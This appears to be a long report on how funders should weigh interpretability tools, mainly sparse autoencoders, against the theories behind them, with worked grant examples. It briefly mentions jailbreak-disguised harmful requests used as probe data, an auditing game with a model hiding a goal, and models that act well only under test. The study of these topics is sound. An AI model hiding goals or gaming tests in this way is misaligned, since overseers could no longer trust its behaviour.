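| Entries kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Entries fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, and they always reconstructed better. So training the whole SAE helps, but the gaps are small for tests that people have used as evidence that an SAE found a model's real features.

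The baselines are also only partly random, since each one trains at least half of the SAE. An entry that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a large overlap, since two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an entry has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any given feature, but this doesn't rule out a partial match. Partial matches probably don't explain all of the baselines' performance, though. When the researchers raised the required similarity to the start from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the maximum similarity with a feature at right angles from 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing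 score from 0.66 to 0.64.

The experiments undermine the metrics most. If an SAE whose entries must stay near random directions scores 0.87 for interpretability, another SAE's score of 0.90 is weak evidence that it has found the network's own features. When an SAE has tens of thousands of entries, almost any topic will match some of them by chance.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about the tool's value because they include only SAEs. A partly random dictionary might also be useful, and a fully trained one might still work less well than a prompt.

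These results are almost no evidence about whether the superposition hypothesis is true. It was true of the artificial data, and three of the four designs still missed more than 90% of the features, so a similar failure on a real network would be unsurprising whether or not the hypothesis held there. Success is also hard to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs produce features even from language models with random parameters, which have learned nothing. If Bricken and colleagues became more confident in superposition because they found readable entries, they probably gave those entries too much weight.

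A better SAE might still recover a real model's features. TopK's success in the artificial tests shows that the design matters, but its lead did not carry over to real activations, where partly random TopK SAEs were again competitive. The features in the main artificial test were also active independently, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues suggest training the same three baselines alongside any new design. If the new design beat all three by a large margin, that would be better evidence that it finds real features than any score so far.

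### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a practical test of SAEs in which they tried to detect harmful user requests to a chat model. The team began recommending proxy tasks some months later.

Researchers expected probes that use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do better than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar kinds of request. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features has fewer chances to do this, and if the features stand for concepts such as danger or violence, the probe should rely on those concepts.

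The 4,046 training examples contained harmful and harmless requests. The team disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) and put other harmful text into innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The 3,850 examples in the final test used requests from other datasets, new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

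The linear probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, with a detection score of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE entry could not fit the training data. Probes using up to about 20 entries were nearly perfect on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

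The team could not tell which assumption had failed, an instance of the Duhem problem. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. Or the SAE might have learned those concepts badly or missed some. It might also have entries for accidental patterns, so restricting the probe to a few entries would not prevent it from fitting those patterns.

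The SAE did help the team prepare the data. In an early version, one of the entries that best separated the two kinds of request responded to question marks. The team noticed that only the harmless data contained questions, and fixed the data. The fix also gave the linear probe cleaner training data, so the final scores don't show how much the SAE contributed.

### Probing 113 datasets

Because a single task might suit SAEs poorly, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. To simulate a practitioner's choice, they tried five standard methods on each task, picked the one that did best on validation data, and scored it on new data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs are useful, the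 score on new data should rise.

When training data was plentiful, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder: they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half the examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, and they did worse than ordinary logistic regression on most of eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data.

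One of these eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". An SAE entry for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The entry's description was accurate for English, but the entry did not represent the general concept of a living room.

Other apparent advantages shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baselines. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat ordinary last-token probes on 2.2% of tasks. Some information is spread across a text, and SAE probes that read the whole text beat the same ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks. That figure dropped to 8.7% after the researchers built an ordinary probe that could also read the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared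 in this way, although the two lead researchers had wanted SAEs to win.

Subhash and Josh found the best case for SAEs in checking datasets. One entry seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled as correct. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from that dataset, the results differed from a quarter of the labels. Another entry revealed that in a dataset for detecting AI-written text, the AI text was more likely to end with a full stop. Logistic regression also exposed both problems, but only after the researchers knew what to look for and had worked out how to inspect the regression. A public library of labelled SAE entries made the work considerably easier. Logistic regression might also miss a flaw that is only the second or third strongest pattern in the data. Subhash and Josh suggest measuring the convenience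 of SAEs directly, with a benchmark in which people have to do a lot of this kind of work in a short time.

### Finding things nobody asked for

Like Nanda, *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts. It argues that the negative results all come from tasks where the researcher already knew the concept.

Movva and colleagues built a method of this kind, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes in three steps. Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes restaurant reviews popular. An SAE first turns each review into a list of active entries. A statistical model then selects the few entries that best predict popularity. Finally, a language model compares reviews that strongly activate an entry with reviews that don't, and describes the difference in words, such as "complains about the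 waiting time". The researcher can then test this hypothesis on new reviews without using the SAE. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses SAEs in a similar way and includes formal statistical testing in the procedure.

This use of SAEs depends very little on the superposition hypothesis. A dictionary entry that mixes two of the network's features, or matches none of them, can still lead researchers to a correct explanation of why reviews are popular.

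SAEs also helped investigators in the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, where a model had a hidden goal. But searching the training data by meaning later proved to be a good baseline, so the game supports SAEs as one way to find suspicious material without showing that the investigators needed them. SAEs may also be unnecessary for generating hypotheses, since a language model can read a sample of popular and unpopular reviews and propose explanations for the difference without a trained dictionary.

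### How reliable are the benchmarks?

If SAEs are best at discovery, developers need a way to compare how well different SAEs do it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of the metrics in SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and found that two failed badly. One of the two, which measures how well an SAE helps remove a misleading correlation, ranked a perfect SAE with the true features of an artificial dataset below 11 of 35 trained ones. At some settings, scores on both metrics fell during training, so an untrained SAE would appear best.

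The most reliable metric was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 probing tasks, though even it did not reliably distinguish close variants of one design. For the older probing test with five datasets, Chanin estimates that two single-run scores based on one entry must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference means much. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in Korznikov and colleagues' probing results is smaller, although they averaged three runs. Random baselines may seem to match trained SAEs partly because the test is too noisy to separate them. Noise is a weaker explanation for the interpretability results, where the gap was 0.03 and Chanin's threshold is only 0.016.

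A reliable interpretability score can still be a poor measure of usefulness. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared how interpretable their entries were with how well they worked for steering. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so in a random pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. When they selected the entries that most changed the model's confidence about its next token, steering improved by about half over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared. Someone choosing entries for steering should evidently judge them by their effects rather than by how easy they are to describe.

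Improving an SAE's reconstruction can make it worse for some purposes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same entries stayed active. In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, raising the number of active entries from 32 to 128 reduced the reconstruction error by about a third in the largest dictionary. But over the same range, entries for rare features went from staying active after a paraphrase about 65% of the time to about 50%. Rare entries often barely make the top k, so another entry can displace them after a small change in wording. A modified training objective recovered about 9 percentage points. Until the problem is fully fixed, an auditor who relies on a rare entry could miss the same idea in different words.

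### What does a failed probe count against?

After the harmful-intent experiment and similar results elsewhere, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority. Nanda said the early hopes were that SAEs would find things nobody anticipated, represent them crisply, and ideally break activations down completely into understandable concepts. He thought probing tested the last two hopes, because a crisp and complete decomposition should have done better.

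Marks disagreed. In Marks's view, the experiment tested a separate claim, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That claim might not hold even for probes built on a perfect SAE, with a clear entry for everything in the model. Marks also thought the failure should count against interpretability methods in general, in a setting where there had never been much reason to expect them to help. People have less need to understand a model's internals if an ordinary classifier works well enough. A linear probe doesn't count as interpretability here, because the user only wants its answer and never examines the direction it found.

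Nanda replied that the decision was based on several failures, known flaws in SAEs and the difficulty of finding good uses for them, and that probing was only one factor. People care about detecting harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. Nanda would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than probes, but the large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

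Their disagreement about the evidence depends mostly on how plausible each side found the claim about generalisation beforehand. Suppose a sparse SAE probe has a 0.8 chance of doing well if the SAE found the right concepts and classifiers built from few concepts generalise better, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. If a reviewer treats these two claims as independent and gives each a probability of 0.5, a failure should lower both to 0.38. Someone who shares Marks's doubts and gives the claim about generalisation a probability of 0.2 should lower their belief that the SAE found the right concepts only from 0.5 to 0.46. The DeepMind team has moved some way towards Marks's view, since it now says it is unsure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. A reader of Kantamneni and colleagues' study raised the same doubt about its tests, partly because they used activations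 from one layer for every task, and the model might not represent the relevant concept as a direction in that layer.

Another result from the DeepMind team avoids the problem. They trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, without limiting the probes to a few entries. On unfamiliar data, these probes scored about 0.05 lower than probes trained on the original activations, or 0.04 lower after further training of the SAE on chat data. This comparison doesn't depend on any claim about the benefits of using few concepts, so it counts directly against the hope that these SAEs capture everything relevant.

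One reader asked whether the test was fair even to an imperfect SAE. The model's concept of harm might differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. An SAE that found the model's concept would then do worse than a probe trained on the human labels, despite doing what its designers wanted. The reader suggested using activations partway through the prompt to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. A poor result on that test would count more heavily against SAEs, since the model's concept is the one that should matter there.

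Marks would also accept a test in which people read the descriptions of SAE entries and decide which ones a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues did this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies but had learned to rely on gender. They removed the entries related to gender, without any data that separated gender from profession. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability may lie in problems like this, where suitable data is hard to get, and only about 35% in discovering unexpected problems. But deleting gendered words also worked well on the biographies, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

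### SAEs as a way of clustering

In the same discussion, a commenter proposed treating SAEs as an unsupervised method for finding patterns in data, like clustering, rather than as a way to discover the true directions a model uses. A shop might cluster its customers into groups such as "students" and "young families" to plan its advertising. The groups can be useful even though nobody thinks they are the only correct way to divide the customers.

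On this view, SAEs have the familiar weaknesses of a clustering method. They give a quick first impression of a model or dataset, but they leave odd gaps and put boundaries in awkward places, and once the user knows what to look for, a supervised method will probably do better. This fits the results: SAEs helped researchers notice the question marks and the wrong grammar labels, while linear probes were better at detecting harmful intent. Chanin also cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of entries reappear when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start, which is quite normal for a clustering method but harder to explain if the entries are the network's own features.

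Marks was happy to call SAEs a tool for "fancy clustering" with some connection to the model's internal mechanisms, and had never expected more. Others had hoped SAEs would lead to a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, which they could search for danger. Marks agreed that these people have much more reason to change their minds. The deletion test shows why the two groups should react so differently:

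| Claim deleted | Can an SAE still suggest hypotheses? | Can it still show that a model has no dangerous feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the same entry usually have something in common | No | No |
| The entries match the network's own features | Yes | No |
| The dictionary includes every important feature | Yes | No |
| Networks store more features than they have dimensions | Yes | Yes, if other evidence supports the two claims above |

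The clustering view also changes which methods an SAE has to compete with. It has to suggest better hypotheses than other clustering methods or a language model that reads the texts, or suggest them with less compute. The commenter thought it unclear whether SAEs could do this, particularly since each one must first be trained. Smith and colleagues suggest looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with less compute, or for other methods with similar effects. A partly random dictionary might even be good enough for a researcher who wants only hypotheses.

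## Making the funding decision

Before deciding how much the theory matters, a funder has to find out what people will do with the tool. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder only to suggest hypotheses needs far less of its theory to be true than a company that uses one to certify a model as safe.

### When the theory has to be true

People who use a tool within its tested range only need evidence that it works there. If a steering vector reliably suppresses a model's suspicion that it is being tested, auditors can keep using it on that model even if nobody can explain why it works. They can test the vector again on each new model, which usually costs much less than settling a theory, so uncertainty about future models does not by itself justify funding theoretical work.

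Repeating the trial doesn't help when people must rely on the tool before they can test it. A model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them. A behaviour that occurs once in a billion conversations will almost certainly not appear in a trial of ten thousand. Some failures would also do too much damage to wait for. Open Philanthropy (2025), a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, took a similar position in a guide for applicants. It prefers experiments to theory wherever experiments can answer the question, but thinks they can't settle questions that require an exhaustive search of a model's possible inputs or outputs.

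In these cases the user needs a reason to expect the tool to work under the new conditions. Suppose someone has measured the speed of sound only in air, at 331 metres per second, and needs to know it in helium. They can't work it out from the measurement alone, but they can with Laplace's formula. At the same pressure and temperature, helium has about a seventh of the density of air, and its γ is 1.67, so the formula correctly gives about 970 metres per second. This result depends on the formula's assumption that a compressed gas warms up and has no time to lose the heat, which had to be true of helium as well as air.

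The funder needs only the parts of an alignment theory that the tool depends on to be true, but those parts must hold for the systems on which people will use the tool. For example, a correct theorem about Bayesian learners with unlimited data is a reason to trust a measurement on a future language model only if that model is similar enough to such a learner.

A tool's track record, like a theory, can also be a reason to expect it to work on new models. If a tool has worked equally well on ten models of steadily increasing size, it will probably work on one twice as large as the largest of them. That record is much weaker evidence about a different kind of model, such as one that tries to mislead the tool's users.

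Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) argues for theory on the grounds that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories, not direct trial and error. But engineers do test rockets a great deal, and they trust the physics because it passed tests elsewhere. The comparison therefore supports funding theories that researchers can check on today's systems more than it supports funding a theory whose only prediction concerns a superintelligence.

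### Three entries in the assessment

A single score for a proposal doesn't show whether the tool or the theory is stronger. A proposal that scores 9 out of 10 for its tool and 3 for its theory averages 6, as does one with the scores reversed, but the funder should fund different work in each case. The assessment should have three separate entries and no combined score.

| Entry | Evidence to record | Spending it can justify |
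|---|---|---|
| Tool | Results against the best simple method on cases someone else chose; full costs; known failures | Engineering, maintenance, training users and larger trials |
| Theory | The claims the tool relies on; how likely its success was without them; tests of the theory's other predictions | Extending the theory, and relying on it where nobody can test the tool |
| Heuristic credit | Useful ideas and failed attempts, with dated notes showing what the theory contributed; whether others had the same ideas without it | A modest grant for the next idea |

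Reviewers should be free to write "not tested" instead of giving a low number, which would make an untested theory look like one that has failed. It also helps if different people write the entries. Someone who would use the tool at work can judge whether it is worth the trouble, while an advocate of a rival theory will be quicker to notice that the result was likely whether or not the theory is true.

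A funder can pay for a tool even if the theory entry isn't strong. In July 2023, two donors gave $25,000 to the independent researcher Joseph Bloom and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, then a game, through the funding site Manifund. Manifund (2026) recounts that Bloom used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and that Neuronpedia became a public interpretability platform used by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neuronpedia's wide use belongs in the tool entry, along with the comparisons in which SAEs lost to simpler methods, rather than in the entry for the superposition hypothesis.

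The heuristic entry is the easiest to fill with stories. Turner's statement that he would not have tried the maze interventions without shard theory is useful evidence, but notes written before the experiments would be better. The reviewer should also ask which ideas from the theory produced no useful results, because the applicant has little reason to mention them.

### An example with invented payoffs

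Suppose a funder can afford only one of two equal grants. Work on the tool will yield 3 units of benefit whether or not the theory is true. Work on the theory will yield 10 units if it is true and nothing if it is false. The expected benefit of the theory grant is 10 times the probability that the theory is true, so it is the better choice when that probability is above 0.3.

The invented tool that edits part of a network gave three possible values for this probability, depending on what the reviewer knew.

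| What the reviewer knows | Belief in the theory | Theory work | Tool work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool works | 0.27 | 2.7 | 3 |
| The tool works and a random edit fails | 0.69 | 6.9 | 3 |
| The tool and a random edit both work | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 |

(If the random edit works as well, the funder should pay for developing that simpler version. The example assumes that this would also yield 3 units.)

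A funder who knows only that the tool works should choose the tool grant, but should first consider paying for the random-edit test. Given that the tool works, a random edit has a 0.89 chance of failing if the theory is true and a 0.15 chance if it is false, so its overall chance of failing is 0.27 × 0.89 + 0.73 × 0.15, or about 0.35. If the edit fails, the funder will switch to theory work worth 6.9 units. Otherwise, the funder will stay with tool work worth 3. The average is 0.35 × 6.9 + 0.65 × 3 = 4.4 units, which is 1.4 more than without the test. If the funder usually pays $100,000 for a unit of benefit, the test is worth up to $140,000, and running it might cost a few thousand.

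A test can't help with this decision if no result could change the decision. Suppose another reviewer gave the theory a probability of only 0.02 before anyone tried the tool. Even if the tool works and the random edit fails, the probability rises only to 0.15, and the tool grant is still better. This reviewer should save the money the test would cost or look for a more decisive test.

The 10 units are the least reliable number in the example, because nobody can measure the benefit of an unfinished theory. If the true figure is 5, the theory work needs a probability above 0.6, and if it is 20, it needs only a probability above 0.15. When reviewers disagree about a grant, they should check whether they disagree about the theory's truth or about how much it would be worth. Further experiments on the tool will not settle a disagreement about the theory's worth.

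Heuristic credit can change the funding decision without making the theory more probable. Suppose the theorists have a good record of finding useful methods, so their work would probably yield 1 unit even if the theory is false. At a belief of 0.27 in the theory, the theory work is then worth 2.7 + 0.73 = 3.43 units, which is more than the tool work is worth.

### Questions and milestones

An applicant can supply most of what the three entries need if the funder asks directly:

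- Who will use the tool, on which systems, and will they be able to test it there before they rely on it?
- Which simple method came closest to matching it, and how long did you spend improving that method?
- Which of the theory's claims could be false without affecting the tool?
- How likely is the result you expect if the theory is true, and how likely does a well-informed critic think it is anyway?
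- How many other things have people tried to build from this theory, and what happened to them?
- If the project fails, what will you suspect first, and how will you check?
- What would you do with the rest of the money if you learned next month that the theory was false?

A funder should ask what the team would do if the theory turned out to be wrong. If the team would carry on much as before, the grant is for the tool. If it would have to stop, the grant depends on the theory, and the funder should look for evidence that supports the theory.

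Milestones should include at least one test that the tool could pass and the theory could fail. For the three tools in this report, they might look like this:

| Project | Milestone for the tool | Milestone for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| LLC estimator | Compare how many changes in training it detects with what a cheap curvature measure detects | Publish the level at which a singularity should hold the estimate, then measure it over a wide range of nβ |
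| Activation steering | Compare it with prompts on which someone has spent the same number of hours | Predict from a model's training which ordinary situations will bring out a motivation, then test the model without steering |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count the planted faults that auditors find in a week with and without it | Compare its entries with partly random dictionaries, and see how many return after retraining |

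The applicant should earn the next payment by running the test properly and publishing the result, favourable or not. If the money depends on a favourable result, the team has a reason to keep adjusting the test until it gets one. The funder can still decide in advance how each result will affect the following grant. For example, if the LLC estimator beats the curvature measure but the estimate keeps drifting, the funder could keep funding software and stop funding plans that assume singularities control learning.

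### What funders ask for now

Some funders separate the tool from the theory. Under Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide, applicants who wanted to apply interpretability methods had to compare them with the strongest available alternatives, including methods that don't look inside the model. Applicants proposing theoretical work on how networks learn could not rely heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic conditions, and had to check that their claims don't commonly fail in real networks. The guide also invited work on the differences between deep learning and the idealised limits that SLT studies, and on the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders.

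A probe, for example, might detect that someone is tricking a model even if the model has no representation of being tricked. Open Philanthropy excluded such a probe from its programme for finding a model's features, but thought it might qualify under practical applications. Whether a probe deserves funding could therefore depend on which of these purposes it is judged against.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports academic research, also considers more than whether a tool works. In its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, it asked whether a project could produce insight that generalises and whether there was a plausible argument that it would reduce the risks from advanced AI. A copy of the call on Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, gives common reasons for rejection, including proposing a tool or benchmark without a credible argument that it measures what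 it should, and not explaining what anyone would learn if the project failed.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025), reviewers judged first-round proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team and its resources were likely to deliver. The fund pays monthly in arrears when grantees submit milestone reports, and requires a final evaluation. The selection criteria would help a reviewer write the tool entry, but none separately covers how far a tool's success supports its theory. Under the innovation criterion, proposals should also offer more than incremental improvement on existing work. Reviewers who applied this strictly might reject someone who wanted only to run a random-edit test on another team's tool, although such a test can be worth far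 more than it costs.

Several funders limit what they commit before they have seen results. In its guide, Open Philanthropy offered planning grants of three or six months for ambitious new approaches. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which did not cover technical research of this kind, describes a usual first grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with renewal once there is more evidence. The same approach would suit a theory whose tool has just had its first success.

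### The funding of Timaeus

Timaeus, a research organisation that applied SLT to alignment, is an example of how these judgments can become mixed as grants grow. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and two colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund for a six-month test of the viability of developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. They had theoretical and empirical reasons to think that phase transitions dominate training, and planned to look for evidence for or against them in a variety of models. They expected to have enough evidence by the end to "confirm" that the programme was viable.

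Looking for phase transitions was a good choice because it tested the theory as well as the tool. But the proposal set no threshold for failure, such as how many models without transitions would count against the approach. In its launch announcement that autumn, Timaeus described the work as a sprint to test the approach's assumptions and warned that success was not guaranteed.

Four people with budgets to give away through Manifund provided $143,000 in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave a further $455,000 later that year, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026).

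The team applied again in 2024, asking for $670,000. In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the team wrote that its earlier research had "validated" developmental interpretability and shown it to be viable. The evidence included LLC estimates on models with up to hundreds of millions of parameters, and phase transitions in simple models. Larger models did not go through the same kind of sharp transition, but the team reported that the LLC revealed more gradual stages in their development and that the same theory applied to these stages.

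Timaeus's claim to have validated a research approach was reasonable as a claim about the tool and the research programme. The LLC estimator ran on much larger networks than before and sometimes showed changes that were barely visible in the loss. A research approach can also be viable before anyone knows whether its theory is true. But the evidence for SLT was weaker than the word "validated" might suggest to a donor. The sharp transitions appeared in the simplest networks, and gradual stages are also to be expected if the LLC is only a general measure of complexity, as Vaintrob argues.

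Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, left a comment that judged the team separately from its theory. Gleave was impressed by how well the team had executed its plans and gave it some credit for popularising the study of networks during training. Gleave withheld judgment on SLT for lack of an in-depth evaluation, but was somewhat sceptical because other elegant approximations had turned out to explain little. Gleave expected the team to notice and change direction if the approach was a dead end. Gleave also disclosed advising Timaeus informally and renting office space to it through FAR.AI. A donor could see that Gleave was recommending the people and that somebody else would have to assess the theory.

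The application raised $80,680, about 12% of the request. In August 2026 Hoogland reported on the four projects the application had described. The team had not built the proposed detector for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), though someone else had succeeded with a closely related method. It never did the project on jailbreaks that use very long prompts. It had also planned evaluations based on a model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. It never published this work in its original form, but some of the ideas appeared in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. The project on simplicity and deception produced a position paper and contributed to *Patterning*. Because the team received so little of the money it requested, the unfinished projects are hardly evidence against SLT. The success of the related backdoor method is some evidence that the team had picked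 a promising idea.

The larger grants came from elsewhere. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants in January 2025, totalling $1,557,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended. The stated reason is that Timaeus wanted to use SLT to understand how training data and network design determine the way models generalise, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". This is a case for exploring the theory, and it doesn't require anyone to think SLT is already established. (Manifund gives higher figures for 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million.)

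In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team announced a new non-profit called Sequent, later renamed Resolution. Hoogland has since confirmed that Timaeus merged into it. A few weeks after the June announcement, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* described a grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The stated purpose is to speed up progress towards higher confidence in alignment, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quoted Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

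Resolution plans to work on several theories, including game theory and methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and it warns that all of its bets could fail. The $160 million therefore shouldn't be read as a verdict on SLT. Resolution also says that SLT might show when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour, but can't determine what that behaviour should be. The conditions on the extra $52 million, as Resolution describes them, concern the organisation's growth and not the result of any scientific test. That may suit a general grant to a new organisation, but whoever decides on its next grant will need separate evidence about each theory.

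Manifund has used this history to score its own early grant. It credited Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divided that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a return of 53 times. By that measure, the first $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million. The calculation shows that the early donors were good at finding a team that larger funders would later support, and Hoogland has said their money let the work start months earlier. But the figure would be the same if SLT were false and the LLC estimator useless, as long as the later funders had still given the money. If each funder treats the previous funder's money as evidence for a theory, the theory can seem increasingly well supported without anyone testing it.

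### Mistakes in both directions

In the invented example, a funder who treats a working tool as proof of its theory loses only 0.3 units by choosing theory work worth 2.7 over tool work worth 3. The loss could be much larger if someone later relies on the theory to keep an AI system safe. Suppose that doing so gains 10 units if the theory is true and loses 20 if it is false. At 0.27 confidence in the theory, the expected loss is almost 12 units. Even at 0.69, the expected gain is only 0.7 units, less than the tool work would bring. A theory can therefore be worth studying even when confidence in it is much too low for a safety plan.

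Funders can also give up on a theory too soon. Suppose a theory has a 0.4 probability of being true, which makes work on it worth 4 units, and the first tool based on it fails. If the method was difficult and the developers had only a one in three chance of implementing it properly, the failure lowers the probability to 0.34. Theory work is then worth 3.4 units, still more than the tool work, so the funder should continue. A second failure with a different cause lowers the probability to 0.29, and the tool work becomes slightly more valuable than the theory work.

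The mistake about credit is easier to miss because it doesn't show up in any one grant. Suppose researchers use a theory to find a good method, the theory turns out to be wrong, and the funder decides they were merely lucky. Other theorists will learn that only true theories get funded, so they will have a reason to present every useful tool as evidence for their theory. If they can get credit for the tool itself, they are freer to admit that the theory behind it has failed. Funders who want honest reports about theories should not let such an admission end a productive team's support.

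Credit for one idea should not last forever, though. A team that found one good method five years ago and nothing since has a weaker claim on exploratory money than it did then, even if people still use the method every day.

### Funding theory before there is a tool

If funders always wait for a working tool, they will support only theories that produce one quickly. Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT) well before anyone used it to measure large neural networks, and someone had to define the learning coefficient before anyone could build an estimator of it. Without SLT, researchers would still have other measures of flatness, but they would not have the exact values of the learning coefficient that they use to check the sampler.

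Another reason to fund theory early is that today's most popular methods might stop working on more capable systems. OpenAI gave this reason in February 2026 when it contributed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company on the importance of research that would matter even if the dominant methods "turn out not to scale". A theory is most valuable when the current tools fail, and by then it may be too late to start developing it.

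Any one theory may be unlikely to succeed, so it makes sense to fund several. If ten theories each have an independent 0.1 chance of leading to something important, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. But their chances may not be independent. Suppose all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 0.5 chance of being true, and each has an independent 0.2 chance of success if it is. Each theory still has a 0.1 chance overall, but the probability of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 0.45. Ten theories that all assume networks represent concepts as directions are therefore a less varied portfolio than ten theories with unrelated assumptions.

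*Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 donation, made on similar grounds, to an organisation that mainly supports basic alignment research. The donor thought some of this research had a low chance of succeeding but might be critical if alignment proves unusually hard. Even so, the donor considered a roughly even mix of basic and applied research a better overall strategy.

Open Philanthropy's guide gives the best reason for caution. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual research and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, because these topics have attracted more interest than their progress justifies. It also admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. A funder with that doubt can't resolve it by asking for a tool, because a clever team could build a useful tool from a worthless theory.

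The funder can ask for a small piece of the theory that others can check. In six months, a team might prove a theorem under assumptions that hold in a toy network, or publish a prediction that the leading rival theory contradicts. Part of the grant could then pay someone outside the team to look for a counterexample. If the theory survives, the funder has a reason to pay for another year. Otherwise, it has spent six months' salaries on the failed attempt.
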